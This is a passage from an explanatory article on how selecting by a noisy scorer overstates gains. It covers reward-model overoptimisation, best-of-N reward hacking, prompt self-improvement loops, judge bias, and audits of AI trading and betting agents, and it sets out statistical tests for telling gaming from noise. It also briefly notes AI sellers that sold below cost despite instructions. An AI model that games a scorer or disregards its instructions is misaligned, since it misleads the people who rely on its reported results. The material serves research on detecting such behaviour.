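*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) makes a similar comparison for programs that search for better prompts. It simulates the gains that selection noise alone would produce if no new prompt were better than the original, then compares the observed gain with them. Two of its runs each gained 6.0 points on the questions used for selection. In one run, that gain was below the median of the simulated gains, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.4 points on fresh questions. In the other, it was above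 the 95th percentile, and 4.4 points remained on fresh questions. The simulation ignores the dependence between successive prompts, so it is only a rough reference.

### When the noise estimate is wrong

The weak point of the excess-gap test is the 0.36. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 7.2 instead of 6, the scores have a standard deviation of 10.8, and selection alone produces a gap of 8.5 in the best of 16. That leaves only 0.5 of the buyer's gap of 9.0 to explain.

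He might notice this mistake by calculating the standard deviation of the scores, which is 10.8 rather than the 10 he expects. But the machines' true values may also vary less than he thought, with a standard deviation of 6.9 instead of 8. The scores then have the standard deviation he expects, selection alone would produce a gap of 9.2, and there is no excess.

The z of 3.8 leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate of 0.36, which remains even if the estimate is unbiased. If the buyer estimated it by fitting a line to the errors of 100 randomly audited machines, the predicted gap at a score of 117.7 has a standard error of about 0.97, which is larger than the 0.68 from the winners. Including both errors lowers z to 2.2.

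Noise in the audit can also hide gaming. When the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 6 and the inspector's have a standard deviation of 4, the differences between scores and inspections have a standard deviation of 7.2. A buyer who uses 7.2 instead of 6 in the formula will attribute the entire gap to noise. Fitting a line to the audited errors avoids this, because inspection errors that are unrelated to the score scatter the points without biasing the line's slope.

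A wrong noise figure can easily create an excess, as a case from genetics shows. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, had earlier examined the same 1,652 variants as Zou and colleagues. Taking the original results at face value, they expected 1,498 to replicate. Correcting for selection reduced the expected number to 888, but they counted only 793 that replicated, a shortfall of 95 that is far too large for chance.

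Many of the papers had reported the largest sample size used in the retest as if it applied to every variant, though some variants had data from fewer people, so the retests were noisier than they appeared. Other papers had retested the variants in people of different continental ancestry, where a real effect may not carry over. Palmer and Pe'er found 39 papers with neither problem, covering 707 variants. Accounting for selection, they expected 458 of these variants to replicate, and 457 did. When they put the inflated sample sizes back, the mismatch between expected and actual replications returned.

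The prediction also depends on the choice of correction. Palmer and Pe'er's method predicted 888 replications from selection alone, and Zou and colleagues' method predicted 973. The difference of 85 is nearly as large as the excess of 95 that Palmer and Pe'er set out to explain.

The buyer must also fit his line to machines that were not gamed, either from before the sellers could adapt or from people who gain nothing from a high score. If every seller was already painting when he fitted it, the extra 5 points look like a general bias and the test shows no excess.

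A supplier can also show an excess without having adapted to the scoring model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers and found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If an investigator pools several models to estimate the noise, a model related to the judge may seem to be exploiting it. The paper recommends calibrating each judge-model pair separately against known answers.

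### A trial on self-improving prompts

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the theory on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The score in their experiments is the model's accuracy on a small "selection set" of questions, not the output of a learned scoring model, and its error comes from which questions happen to be in the set. They measured true value as accuracy on 600 other questions.

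Each run starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores the new versions on the selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang call this adoption a commit. A run lasts 20 generations and uses the same selection set throughout. The main experiments used two small Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and school maths (GSM8K).

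In their model of one generation, the measured gain of a new version has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + common error + own error

All four versions compete with the same current instruction on the same questions. If that instruction was lucky on those questions, all four look worse by the same amount, and this is the common error. (Hu and Tang call it "shared", but the new versions share it, not two scorers.) It doesn't affect which version wins. On a fresh selection set it also averages zero, so the expected overstatement has the same form as the machine buyer's gap:

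expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × standard deviation of (true gain + own error) × κ

Here h² is the share of the variance among the four versions that comes from real differences, and κ for four candidates is 1.03.

The rule for accepting a version adds to this gap. After the first generation, most rewrites made the model worse, and the loop accepts a harmful version only if random error in its favor exceeds the harm. Suppose a candidate has a true effect of −5 points and an error with a standard deviation of 5. Its error averages zero over all possible selection sets, but 7.6 points over those where the loop accepts it.

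Hu and Tang compared these predictions with 72 commits made in the first generation, before any earlier choice had depended on the selection set. They took the distribution of true gains from separate pilot runs and the noise from each run's own scores. The observed and predicted overstatements, in percentage points, were:

| Questions in selection set | Commits | Observed | Predicted | Predicted without the acceptance rule |
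|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 27 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 24 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Ignoring the acceptance rule would have left an excess of about 3 points unexplained at 16 questions. With the rule included, the predicted and observed averages agree closely, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the 95% interval for the difference at 16 questions runs from −3.4 to +4.0. The predictions were further off in individual settings. The smaller model's commits overstated their gains by 1.9 points on TREC, where 5.9 was predicted, and by 12.9 points on Banking77, where 7.0 was predicted, though these figures come from only six and four commits, respectively. Hu and Tang made this comparison after seeing the runs, and they describe the result as agreement on average, not calibration.

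After its first commit, the loop rewrites an instruction that was already selected for its score on the same questions. Selection then starts to become directed search, because past scores influence which candidates exist. On average, these later commits overstated their gains by less than the model for fresh questions predicts (5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 questions). Hu and Tang tentatively suggest that this is because a new version must beat an instruction whose score is already inflated.

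The errors still accumulate. With 16 questions, the current instruction's score exceeded its true accuracy by an average of 7.6 points over the first three generations and 13.6 over the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error. With 256 questions, the gap over the last ten generations was 1.7 points. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised their own scores by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC but made no detectable difference on GSM8K. Stricter acceptance rules, including one that required the winner to beat the current instruction again on a second half of the questions, did not improve whole runs.

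Hu and Tang also examined two published prompt optimisers. GEPA builds new prompts from earlier ones and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which it reuses throughout. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain was 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. MIPROv2 chooses from a largely fixed pool of prompts, and its overstatement on TREC was 5.5 points against a predicted 9.0. This difference would be expected if GEPA's building on high-scoring prompts is directed search and MIPROv2's choosing among prompts is only selection on noise. But each arm had only five runs, and Hu and Tang did not set out to test this.

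They also tried correcting a loop's reported gain with its own data, by shrinking each winner's lead according to h². Over 151 runs with 16 questions, this cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7. Within single settings, the corrected figure was still off by between −8.5 and +5.8 points, because an error shared by all the candidates doesn't show up in the differences between them. Scoring only the first and the current instruction on 64 fresh questions removed the bias. It also reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7, while the true gain averaged 6.2 points.

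## When stronger selection lowers true value without an adversary

With normal errors, the machine buyer's winners become more overrated as the batch grows, but they also become more valuable. With some other error distributions, the winners' true value can fall while their scores keep rising, even in a fixed set of machines that nobody has altered. If an audit finds this pattern, it looks like gaming, because we don't expect a wider choice to leave the buyer with worse machines.

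### Overoptimisation curves

The classic evidence is from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then picked the best of n answers by proxy score and looked up each winner's gold score. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This curve fitted the gold score well:

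gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far best-of-n moves the output from the generator's usual answers, α is the initial rate of gain and β is the rate at which the gain wears off. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and larger proxy models had a smaller β. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict a run with n up to 60,000.

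*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In both experiments the "true" value is the gold model's score, so the curves do not show the gold model's errors.

The 2022 experiment also trained policies by reinforcement learning, which is directed search, whereas best-of-n from a frozen generator is selection on noise. The gold scores for the two methods followed similar curves when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores and peaked at a higher gold score, but both curves rose and then fell. An investigator therefore can't tell from the curve alone which process produced it.

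Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in true value, because under them the average true value rises in a straight line with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or something besides noise contributed, and they attributed the fall mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the error distribution alone can make stronger selection lower true value. In one of the paper's models, a user keeps only inputs that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have light tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, the average true value of the remaining inputs keeps rising as long as better inputs exist. If the errors have heavy tails, much heavier than those of the true values, the average eventually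 falls back to that of unselected inputs, however high the scores.

Kwa and colleagues also examined real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. This suggests that its errors are light-tailed but doesn't establish it, because the scores combine true value and error. Kwa and colleagues also thought that real errors probably depend on true value, in which case the theory's reassuring result, which assumes independence, doesn't cover them.

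### Why the top ranks decide the result

Gui and colleagues start from ranks instead of scores. Let u be an input's rank as a fraction, so that an input at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others, and let Q(u) be the average true value of inputs at that rank. A candidate at rank u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so

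average true value of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The average is therefore weighted, and the weight shifts towards the top ranks as N grows. The top 1% of scores gets 1 − 0.99^N of the weight, which is 15% at N = 16, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. A scorer can be accurate on 99% of inputs and still pick badly at N = 256. The usual benchmarks for reward models average over all ranks, so the problem would hardly affect their results.

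Because only ranks matter, an investigator can use this formula without first putting the scores and the true values on a common scale.

The formula also limits how the average true value from best-of-N can change as N grows. An extra candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current best, and the average gain or loss is then the difference in Q between their ranks. If Q rises all the way to the top rank, a larger N never hurts. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-N average either does the same or falls from the start. So if that average falls as N grows, higher-scoring inputs must be worse on average somewhere near the top.

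### How the tail of the errors bends the curve

An input with a very high score may be good and slightly overrated, or poor and hugely overrated. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In a simplified version of the invented market, half the machines are bad ones worth 92 and half are good ones worth 108. The mean value is still 100 and the standard deviation is still 8. The table shows the odds that a machine with a given score is good, for four kinds of error. In the first three columns, the errors have a standard deviation of 6 for every machine. In the last column, the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 8 for bad machines and 3 for good ones.

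| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal, noisier on bad machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 1,200 | 43 | 37 | 6.9 |
| 132 | 1.5 million | 43 | 7.1 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 200 | over 10^19 | 43 | 1.9 | practically zero |

When errors are normally distributed, larger errors become rare at an increasing rate. A bad machine needs 16 more points of error than a good one to reach the same score, so the higher the score, the less likely it is to have come from a bad machine. Higher scores are therefore stronger evidence of quality, and selection keeps helping.

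The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each additional point of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor. Those 16 points therefore reduce it by the same amount proportionally at any high score. The odds stay at 43 to 1, and the average true value levels off at 107.6.

Student's t distribution with few degrees of freedom has heavy tails. An error of 108 is still about half as likely as one of 92, so a score of 200 is only weak evidence that the machine is good. As scores rise further, the odds that it is good approach 1 to 1, and the average true value falls back toward 100. Gui and colleagues prove that even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has this effect, and that making them rarer only delays it.

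The last column is the most troubling, because its errors are normal. Bad machines have more variable errors, so they supply nearly all the very high scores. At extreme scores this advantage grows with the square of the score, whereas the advantage of being worth more grows only in proportion to it. Picking the highest score can therefore end up worse than picking at random:

| Machines per batch | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
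|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 109.1 | 106.4 |
| 16 | 112.4 | 107.1 |
| 64 | 114.4 | 106.5 |
| 256 | 116.2 | 105.0 |
| 1,000 | 118.0 | 102.2 |
| 10,000 | 121.6 | 94.9 |

Nobody in this market has painted a machine or turned down an offer. The scorer's errors still average zero, with an overall standard deviation of about 6, and its reliability is still about 0.64. A buyer who applied the formula for normal errors to the best of 1,000 would predict a gap of 6.5, find one of 15.8, and wrongly attribute the extra 9.3 to gaming.

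Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same mechanism as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. With normally distributed scores, the rise and fall occurs when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more spread. They estimate the N at which the wrong answers catch up:

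N* = exp[(difference in mean scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For the market above, this gives N* = exp(16²/(2 × 5²)), or about 167. Yano and colleagues describe N* as a rough scale, not the best N, and here it is very rough: true value peaks at batches of about ten, and a bad machine becomes the more likely winner only at around 2,000. The early rise in true value depends on how often a right answer outscores a wrong one in a direct comparison, which most benchmarks measure, while the later fall depends on the tails of the score distributions.

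Gui and colleagues checked their theory on 162 combinations of true-value distribution, error distribution and correlation between score and true value, with N up to 512. For the 54 combinations with uniformly distributed true values, the four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced a clear fall in true value at all six correlations, while normal and Laplace errors produced no clear fall. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The peak moved from N = 12 to N = 32, and the later drop shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

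In 12 more combinations, the size of normal errors depended on true value. When the errors were larger on bad inputs, true value fell in four of six cases, and in the worst case it ended lower than random choice would give. In one of the four, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

### How often real reward models fail this way

These simulations show what can happen, but not how often. In a controlled test, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 school maths problems, then scored the same answers with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight curves, one for each model on each problem set, had a statistically clear fall.

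One clear failure occurred when the reward models saw the answers without the questions. On the competition problems, the share of the Tulu-3 8B reward model's picks that were correct peaked at N = 4 and was 0.0597 lower at N = 256 (95% interval 0.0316 to 0.0878). Answers in its top 1% of scores were correct less often than average, but more often than average when the question was included. Both conditions used the same candidates, so the fall can't have come from answers adapting to the reward model.

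The missing question explains at most part of the failure. Replacing the question with the words "[Question omitted]", while keeping the usual format of user message and reply, gave a drop of only 0.0082, which could easily be chance. The answer-only condition also presented the answer as if the user had written it, and this change of format may have caused much of the failure.

For a broader sample, they tested 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt were correct less often than all 32. All six involved Python programming problems. Only one, the Eurus 7B reward model, showed a clear rise and fall. It did best at N = 2 and had lost 0.059 by N = 32. In three others, selecting by score was significantly harmful at any N above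 1. Those three models ranked a correct program above an incorrect one less than half the time, so their failure wasn't confined to the highest-scoring answers.

The highest-scoring wrong programs were slightly longer and more polished than other wrong ones, but Gui and colleagues don't claim that polish caused the high scores. A high score from Eurus was a good sign for programs by a Llama model but a bad sign for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The two models may simply make different mistakes, so a difference like this isn't enough to show that one of them is gaming the scorer.

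Failures also occur outside code. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used the OASST reward model to select among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On school maths, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues attribute the falls to unusual answers, for which the reward model had no comparable training examples. They trained a second network on typical answers and subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer that this network handled poorly. With the penalty, accuracy on school maths was still 81.1% at N = 512. That supports their explanation, although a penalty can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The public pools in PPE stop at 32 answers, so a fall that begins later would not appear in them.

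Gui and colleagues also tested whether a user could catch the problem in advance. They split the prompts for each combination into halves. If the top four answers in one half were worse than average, they found the N that worked best there and capped N at that value in the other half, then swapped the halves. Compared with always using N = 32, this raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68) and by 9.2 points in the six with bad top scores. A softer rule that usually, but not always, picks the highest-scoring answer did about as well.

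In 98% of comparisons between a half that benefited and one that didn't, the warning sign gave a higher risk to the half that benefited. Ordinary ranking accuracy distinguished the two in 97% of comparisons, so a user who already has that measure loses little by relying on it here. Both percentages are imprecise because only nine of the 130 halves clearly benefited. A third predictor, the spread of the highest scores, did worse than chance. The distribution of scores, which Kwa and colleagues examined, is thus a weak substitute for knowing which high-scoring answers are right.

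### Robots that check their moves in simulation

In most of these experiments, the scorer's errors are those that remain after training. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, deliberately built errors into the scorer. They used a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and instructions. At each step, the model proposed N short sequences of actions. A second simulation predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

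They introduced three kinds of error, only in the scoring simulation. One added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres on each axis, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The proposing model stayed the same throughout and had no access to the scores. Over 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each, the results were:

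| Scoring simulation | N | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Selection with a faulty simulation did slightly better overall than no selection, but the errors removed much of the benefit to the robot, especially for safety.

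Results got worse on some groups of tasks as N grew. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with the arm responding too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. With 18 attempts per task instead of ten, it fell from 77% to 64%. The predicted score of the chosen actions also fell over that range, so this wasn't a case of value falling while scores rose.

The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks, with noisy positions, fit that description better. From N = 30 to N = 75, the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so the examples show that a decline can occur but not how often it does.

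Their analysis of single decisions is better evidence for the mechanism. They took saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, removed every action that the simulation predicted to be unsafe, and picked the highest-scoring action left. This rule chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with 75. The larger set contained more actions that were dangerous but looked safe. Part of the increase may instead arise because the five-candidate count left out 268 decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, while the 75-candidate count left out none.

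Choosing less strictly helped somewhat. When the robot picked among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, safe completion with the over-responsive arm rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. The best degree of randomness differed across the three kinds of error.

### Auditing the top of the curve

An investigator can trace this curve with a pool of K candidates whose scores and true values are both known. Put the candidates in order from the lowest score to the highest, and let r(j) be the true value of the jth. For any N up to K,

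estimated best-of-N value = sum over j from N to K of r(j) × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that candidate j would be the highest-scoring of N candidates drawn at random from the pool. With four candidates and N = 2, the weights from the second-lowest score to the highest are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Candidates with tied scores each get the average true value of the tied group. Gui and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased. When N equals K, however, it rests on a single candidate, so the investigator needs to average over many pools.

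If auditing a whole pool costs too much, the buyer can oversample the top-scoring machines and reweight the results, as he did for the average error. He then compares the average true value of the top-scoring machines with the average for all machines. For batches of N machines, he should use the top 1/N of scores, because best-of-N selection depends mainly on those.

Selected machines can still beat the market average after stronger selection has started to lower their true value. In the market where bad machines have noisier scores, the average true value is 107.2 in the top tenth of scores, 105.9 in the top hundredth and 101.3 in the top thousandth. All three are above the market average of 100, so the decline shows only when they are compared with each other. Telling 105.9 from 107.2 takes over 100 inspections within the top hundredth, which requires scoring more than 10,000 machines.

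Testing on a pool of candidates cannot rule out a fall in true value when N is larger than the pool. Suppose the scorer is badly wrong about one input in 100,000 and always gives it a top score. Only about one in 3,000 batches of 32 includes such an input, so the average result at N = 32 hardly changes. At N = 1,000,000, nearly every batch includes one, and the scorer selects it. Two scorers can therefore look the same in every test up to N = 32, yet at much larger N one can select good candidates and the other bad ones. Gui and colleagues prove that no pool is large enough to rule out a later fall, and they advise against extending a rising curve beyond the pool. The 2022 formula did extend successfully from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates, but this depended on the curve staying smooth, which the first 1,000 could not guarantee.

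The buyer can use the same audit to correct the excess-gap test. He can take machines that nobody had reason to game and measure their average error at the scores his suppliers' machines receive, instead of assuming that errors account for 36% of a score's distance from the mean at every score. If the suppliers' machines are overrated by more than that average, the shape of the errors does not explain the excess. If no ungamed machine has scored as high as theirs, he has no baseline at that score, and a large gap there could still come from selection on noise.

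## Testing for loss against simple baselines

The excess-gap test requires an estimate of the scorer's noise, which the buyer may not have at the scores his suppliers' machines receive. He can run a cruder test without one by checking whether he would have made more money with a simple rule that uses no learned scorer, such as buying nothing. If so, something has gone wrong, however the scorer's errors are distributed.

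### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is to refuse every deal. It earns zero in any market, so the buyer can compare his results with it without extra data. However, a buyer with a bad scorer can still beat it in a boom, because every machine gains value between purchase and resale, and a buyer with perfect valuations can lose to it in a slump.

Comparing the scorer's picks with random picks from the same inputs tests whether its ranking adds anything. The comparison controls for market changes because a boom raises the value of the random picks too. This baseline suits best-of-N, where the user can compare the highest-scoring answer with one drawn at random. A second baseline, paying the same price for every machine, tests whether the scorer's individual valuations improve on a flat price.

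The choice of baseline can change the conclusion, as research on AI stock traders shows. *StockBench* (2025) concludes that language models can trade profitably, because most of those it tested beat a buy-and-hold strategy, which returned 0.4% over four months. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, used stricter comparisons for 91 runs of six models on replayed US markets. One comparison matched each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill, and Wang judged them no better than chance. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every model.

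Small margins can also be due to luck. Several models in *StockBench* returned a little over 2%. In Wang's experiments, which covered longer periods, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart.

A fair baseline uses only what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Wang gives two examples of results distorted by hindsight. In the first, the benchmark's 56 companies, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. The list contains today's large companies, so it favours those that went on to do well. The second is a rule of buying a company's shares after good earnings news and betting against them after bad news. It appeared to gain 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because many headlines came out after the market had closed.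 When trades could happen only after publication, the rule lost 0.067%. The machine buyer would make the same mistake if he picked his flat price after seeing the resale prices.

Trading volume can also mislead, since a losing trader who trades less loses less. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, one model's share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points and its largest drop from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. Rules like this changed how much stock the models held rather than which stocks they picked. The buyer should therefore compare profit per deal as well as total profit.

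### What losing to refusal shows

A system can nearly always refuse a deal, so one that keeps doing worse than refusal has a fault. This also makes refusal a natural baseline for bargaining experiments such as those in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where AI sellers sometimes sold below cost despite instructions not to. But the losses may come from a general bias in the scorer, a falling market, trading costs or selection on noise, none of which requires anyone to have adapted to the scorer.

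*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave language models historical football data and bookmakers' odds, and told them to grow a sum of money over the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models had to bet on every match day, but they could bet as little as a penny, which is very close to not betting. Every model lost money on average over five runs, with the best losing 8%. Only three of 25 runs made a profit.

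The odds were historical, so no bookmaker was adapting to these models. They included a margin of about 5.3%, so random bets would also lose. Grady and colleagues suggest further causes, including unsophisticated strategies, too little allowance for estimation error, and data or software that limited the models' performance. The market may also have been hard to beat. In the standard theory of repeated betting, even with no bookmaker's margin, a bettor's money grows only if his probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. A bettor with a good model therefore loses to a more accurate market, because he bets where the model differs from the odds, and many of those differences are the model's errors.

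The cause is clearer in Hu and Tang's work on self-improving prompts, where refusing a rewrite means keeping the current instruction. In one analysis, they replayed single decisions, each with a fresh set of 16 questions. Accepting the best-scoring rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision (95% interval 0.03 to 0.82). Refusing every rewrite would have been better, because most were harmful and 16 questions were too few to identify the good ones.

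A stricter rule, calibrated on earlier runs, avoided the loss, mainly by accepting a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The rewrites it accepted were harmful about as often as before (59% against 58%). A new rule that beats a losing one may therefore be no better at identifying harmful rewrites, and may simply accept fewer rewrites overall.

### Comparing two rules on two groups of machines

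To narrow down the cause, the buyer can check whether the scorer does worse on his suppliers' machines than on machines drawn at random, and whether a simple rule's results worsen as much. For example, he might quote 1 less than the score to leave a margin, and the simple rule might be to quote a flat price of 99.6.

He applies both rules to a random audit sample of the market, and works out what he would earn if every owner sold. He then does the same for the machines that suppliers actually sold him at the scorer's quotes, working out on paper what he would have earned had he paid 99.6 for each. The average profits per machine, all invented, are:

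| Rule | Machines drawn at random | Machines the suppliers sold him |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's quote | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Flat price | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The scorer earns 2.2 less on the suppliers' machines than on random ones, and the flat price earns 0.3 less. The difference is the selection effect:

selection effect = (−1.2 − 1.0) − (0.1 − 0.4) = −1.9

This calculation assumes that a worse group of machines harms both rules equally. A general fall in resale prices does, so the subtraction removes its effect, but other changes harm one rule more than the other.

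Both rules buy the same machines here, so the resale values cancel when the buyer subtracts one profit from the other, leaving only the difference in price. A selection effect of −1.9 therefore means no more than that the suppliers' machines score 1.9 above the market average. Whether they deserve those scores depends on the separate profits, as these invented cases show:

| Suppliers' machines | True value, compared with market | Score, compared with market | Profit, scorer | Profit, flat price | Selection effect |
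|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | −0.3 | +1.9 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| Better machines, scored correctly | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +2.3 | −1.9 |
| Ordinary machines, sorted by score | +1.2 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +1.6 | −1.9 |
| Machines with hidden wear | −2.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| The example, with visible wear added | −3.3 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −2.9 | +1.1 |

Honest suppliers with better machines produce the same −1.9 as the example, and so does selection on noise alone, but in both cases using the scorer still makes money. In the example, using the scorer loses money while the flat price roughly breaks even, so the machines score higher without being worth more. The excess-gap test supports this conclusion, because the scorer overrates these machines by 2.2 on average and selection on noise would account for only 0.7 at their average score.

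Hidden wear produces no selection effect, because neither the scorer nor the flat price accounts for it. If suppliers bring worn machines because the scorer doesn't detect the wear, they are still gaming it, but they could game a flat price in the same way. Visible wear can also hide gaming, because the scorer lowers its quotes for visibly worn machines and the flat price does not. This makes the flat price look worse and turns the selection effect positive.

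The +0.1 is also hypothetical, because a real offer of 99.6 would attract different sellers. If every owner made an informed choice about whether to accept, the buyer would lose 6.2 per deal with the flat price and 4.4 with the scorer's quotes. The selection effect would be +1.2, even though every owner would be exploiting the scorer's errors. A live trial therefore shows which rule earns more, but the buyer needs the paper comparison to check whether the scorer's errors attracted the machines.

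Comparing rules on the same machines also removes much of the noise. With 200 suppliers' machines and 1,000 random ones, the selection effect has a standard error of about 0.8. It would be about 1.3 if each of the four averages came from 200 separate deals with a standard deviation of 9. Both standard errors are calculated for independent deals.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) makes this kind of paired comparison for AI traders. Buying a company's shares before every earnings announcement gained 0.71% per announcement in 2020 and lost 0.33% in 2026, so results from different years are weak evidence of who trades better. On the same announcements, the difference between one agent's average result and a control's ranged from −0.13% to +0.03%, depending on the model.

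### Is the loss more than bad luck?

Suppose the −1.2 is the average profit over 200 deals, and the profits have a standard deviation of 9. (The scorer's errors contribute a standard deviation of 6 and luck in resale about 6.7, which combine to 9 because variances add.) If the deals are independent, the standard error is 9/√200, or 0.64, which puts the average 1.89 standard errors below zero. If the true average were zero, a result at least this bad would occur about 3% of the time (a one-sided p-value of about 0.03).

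But the 200 deals came from 20 suppliers, with ten deals each, and deals with the same supplier tend to turn out alike. One supplier may look after his machines while another runs them into the ground. If any two deals with the same supplier have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average rises by this factor:

1 + (deals per supplier − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

The 200 deals now carry only as much information as 105 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.88, and the p-value to about 0.09. The buyer can get this result without estimating the correlation, by averaging each supplier's ten deals and running an ordinary t-test on the 20 averages.

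To settle the question, he should find more suppliers. Doubling their number to 40, with ten deals each, would reduce the standard error to 0.62. More deals with the same 20 suppliers, however many, could not reduce it below 0.64.

If he doesn't want to assume a normal distribution, he can use a cluster bootstrap. He draws 20 suppliers at random from his list, allowing repeats, and computes the average profit over all their deals. He repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true average. With only 20 suppliers, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

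A cluster should group results that are affected by the same chance events. Wang treats all of a model's decisions on one day as a cluster, because the same market moves affect them. For some of their intervals, Hu and Tang resampled whole generations of rewritten instructions. They warn that this still understates the uncertainty, because the generations in each setting came from only one or two runs. The machine buyer has a similar problem if a slump hits all 20 suppliers in the same month.

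### Sign and permutation tests

The sign test counts the suppliers on whom the buyer lost money overall. It ignores the size of the losses, so one unusually large deal cannot swing the result as it can an average. In the example, he lost money on 15 of 20 suppliers. If each supplier were equally likely to show a profit or a loss, 15 or more would show a loss about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02.

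However, the buyer can lose on most suppliers and still make money overall. If he lost 1 per deal on 15 suppliers and gained 4 per deal on the other five, he would be ahead by 0.25 per deal on average, but the sign test would still give 0.02.

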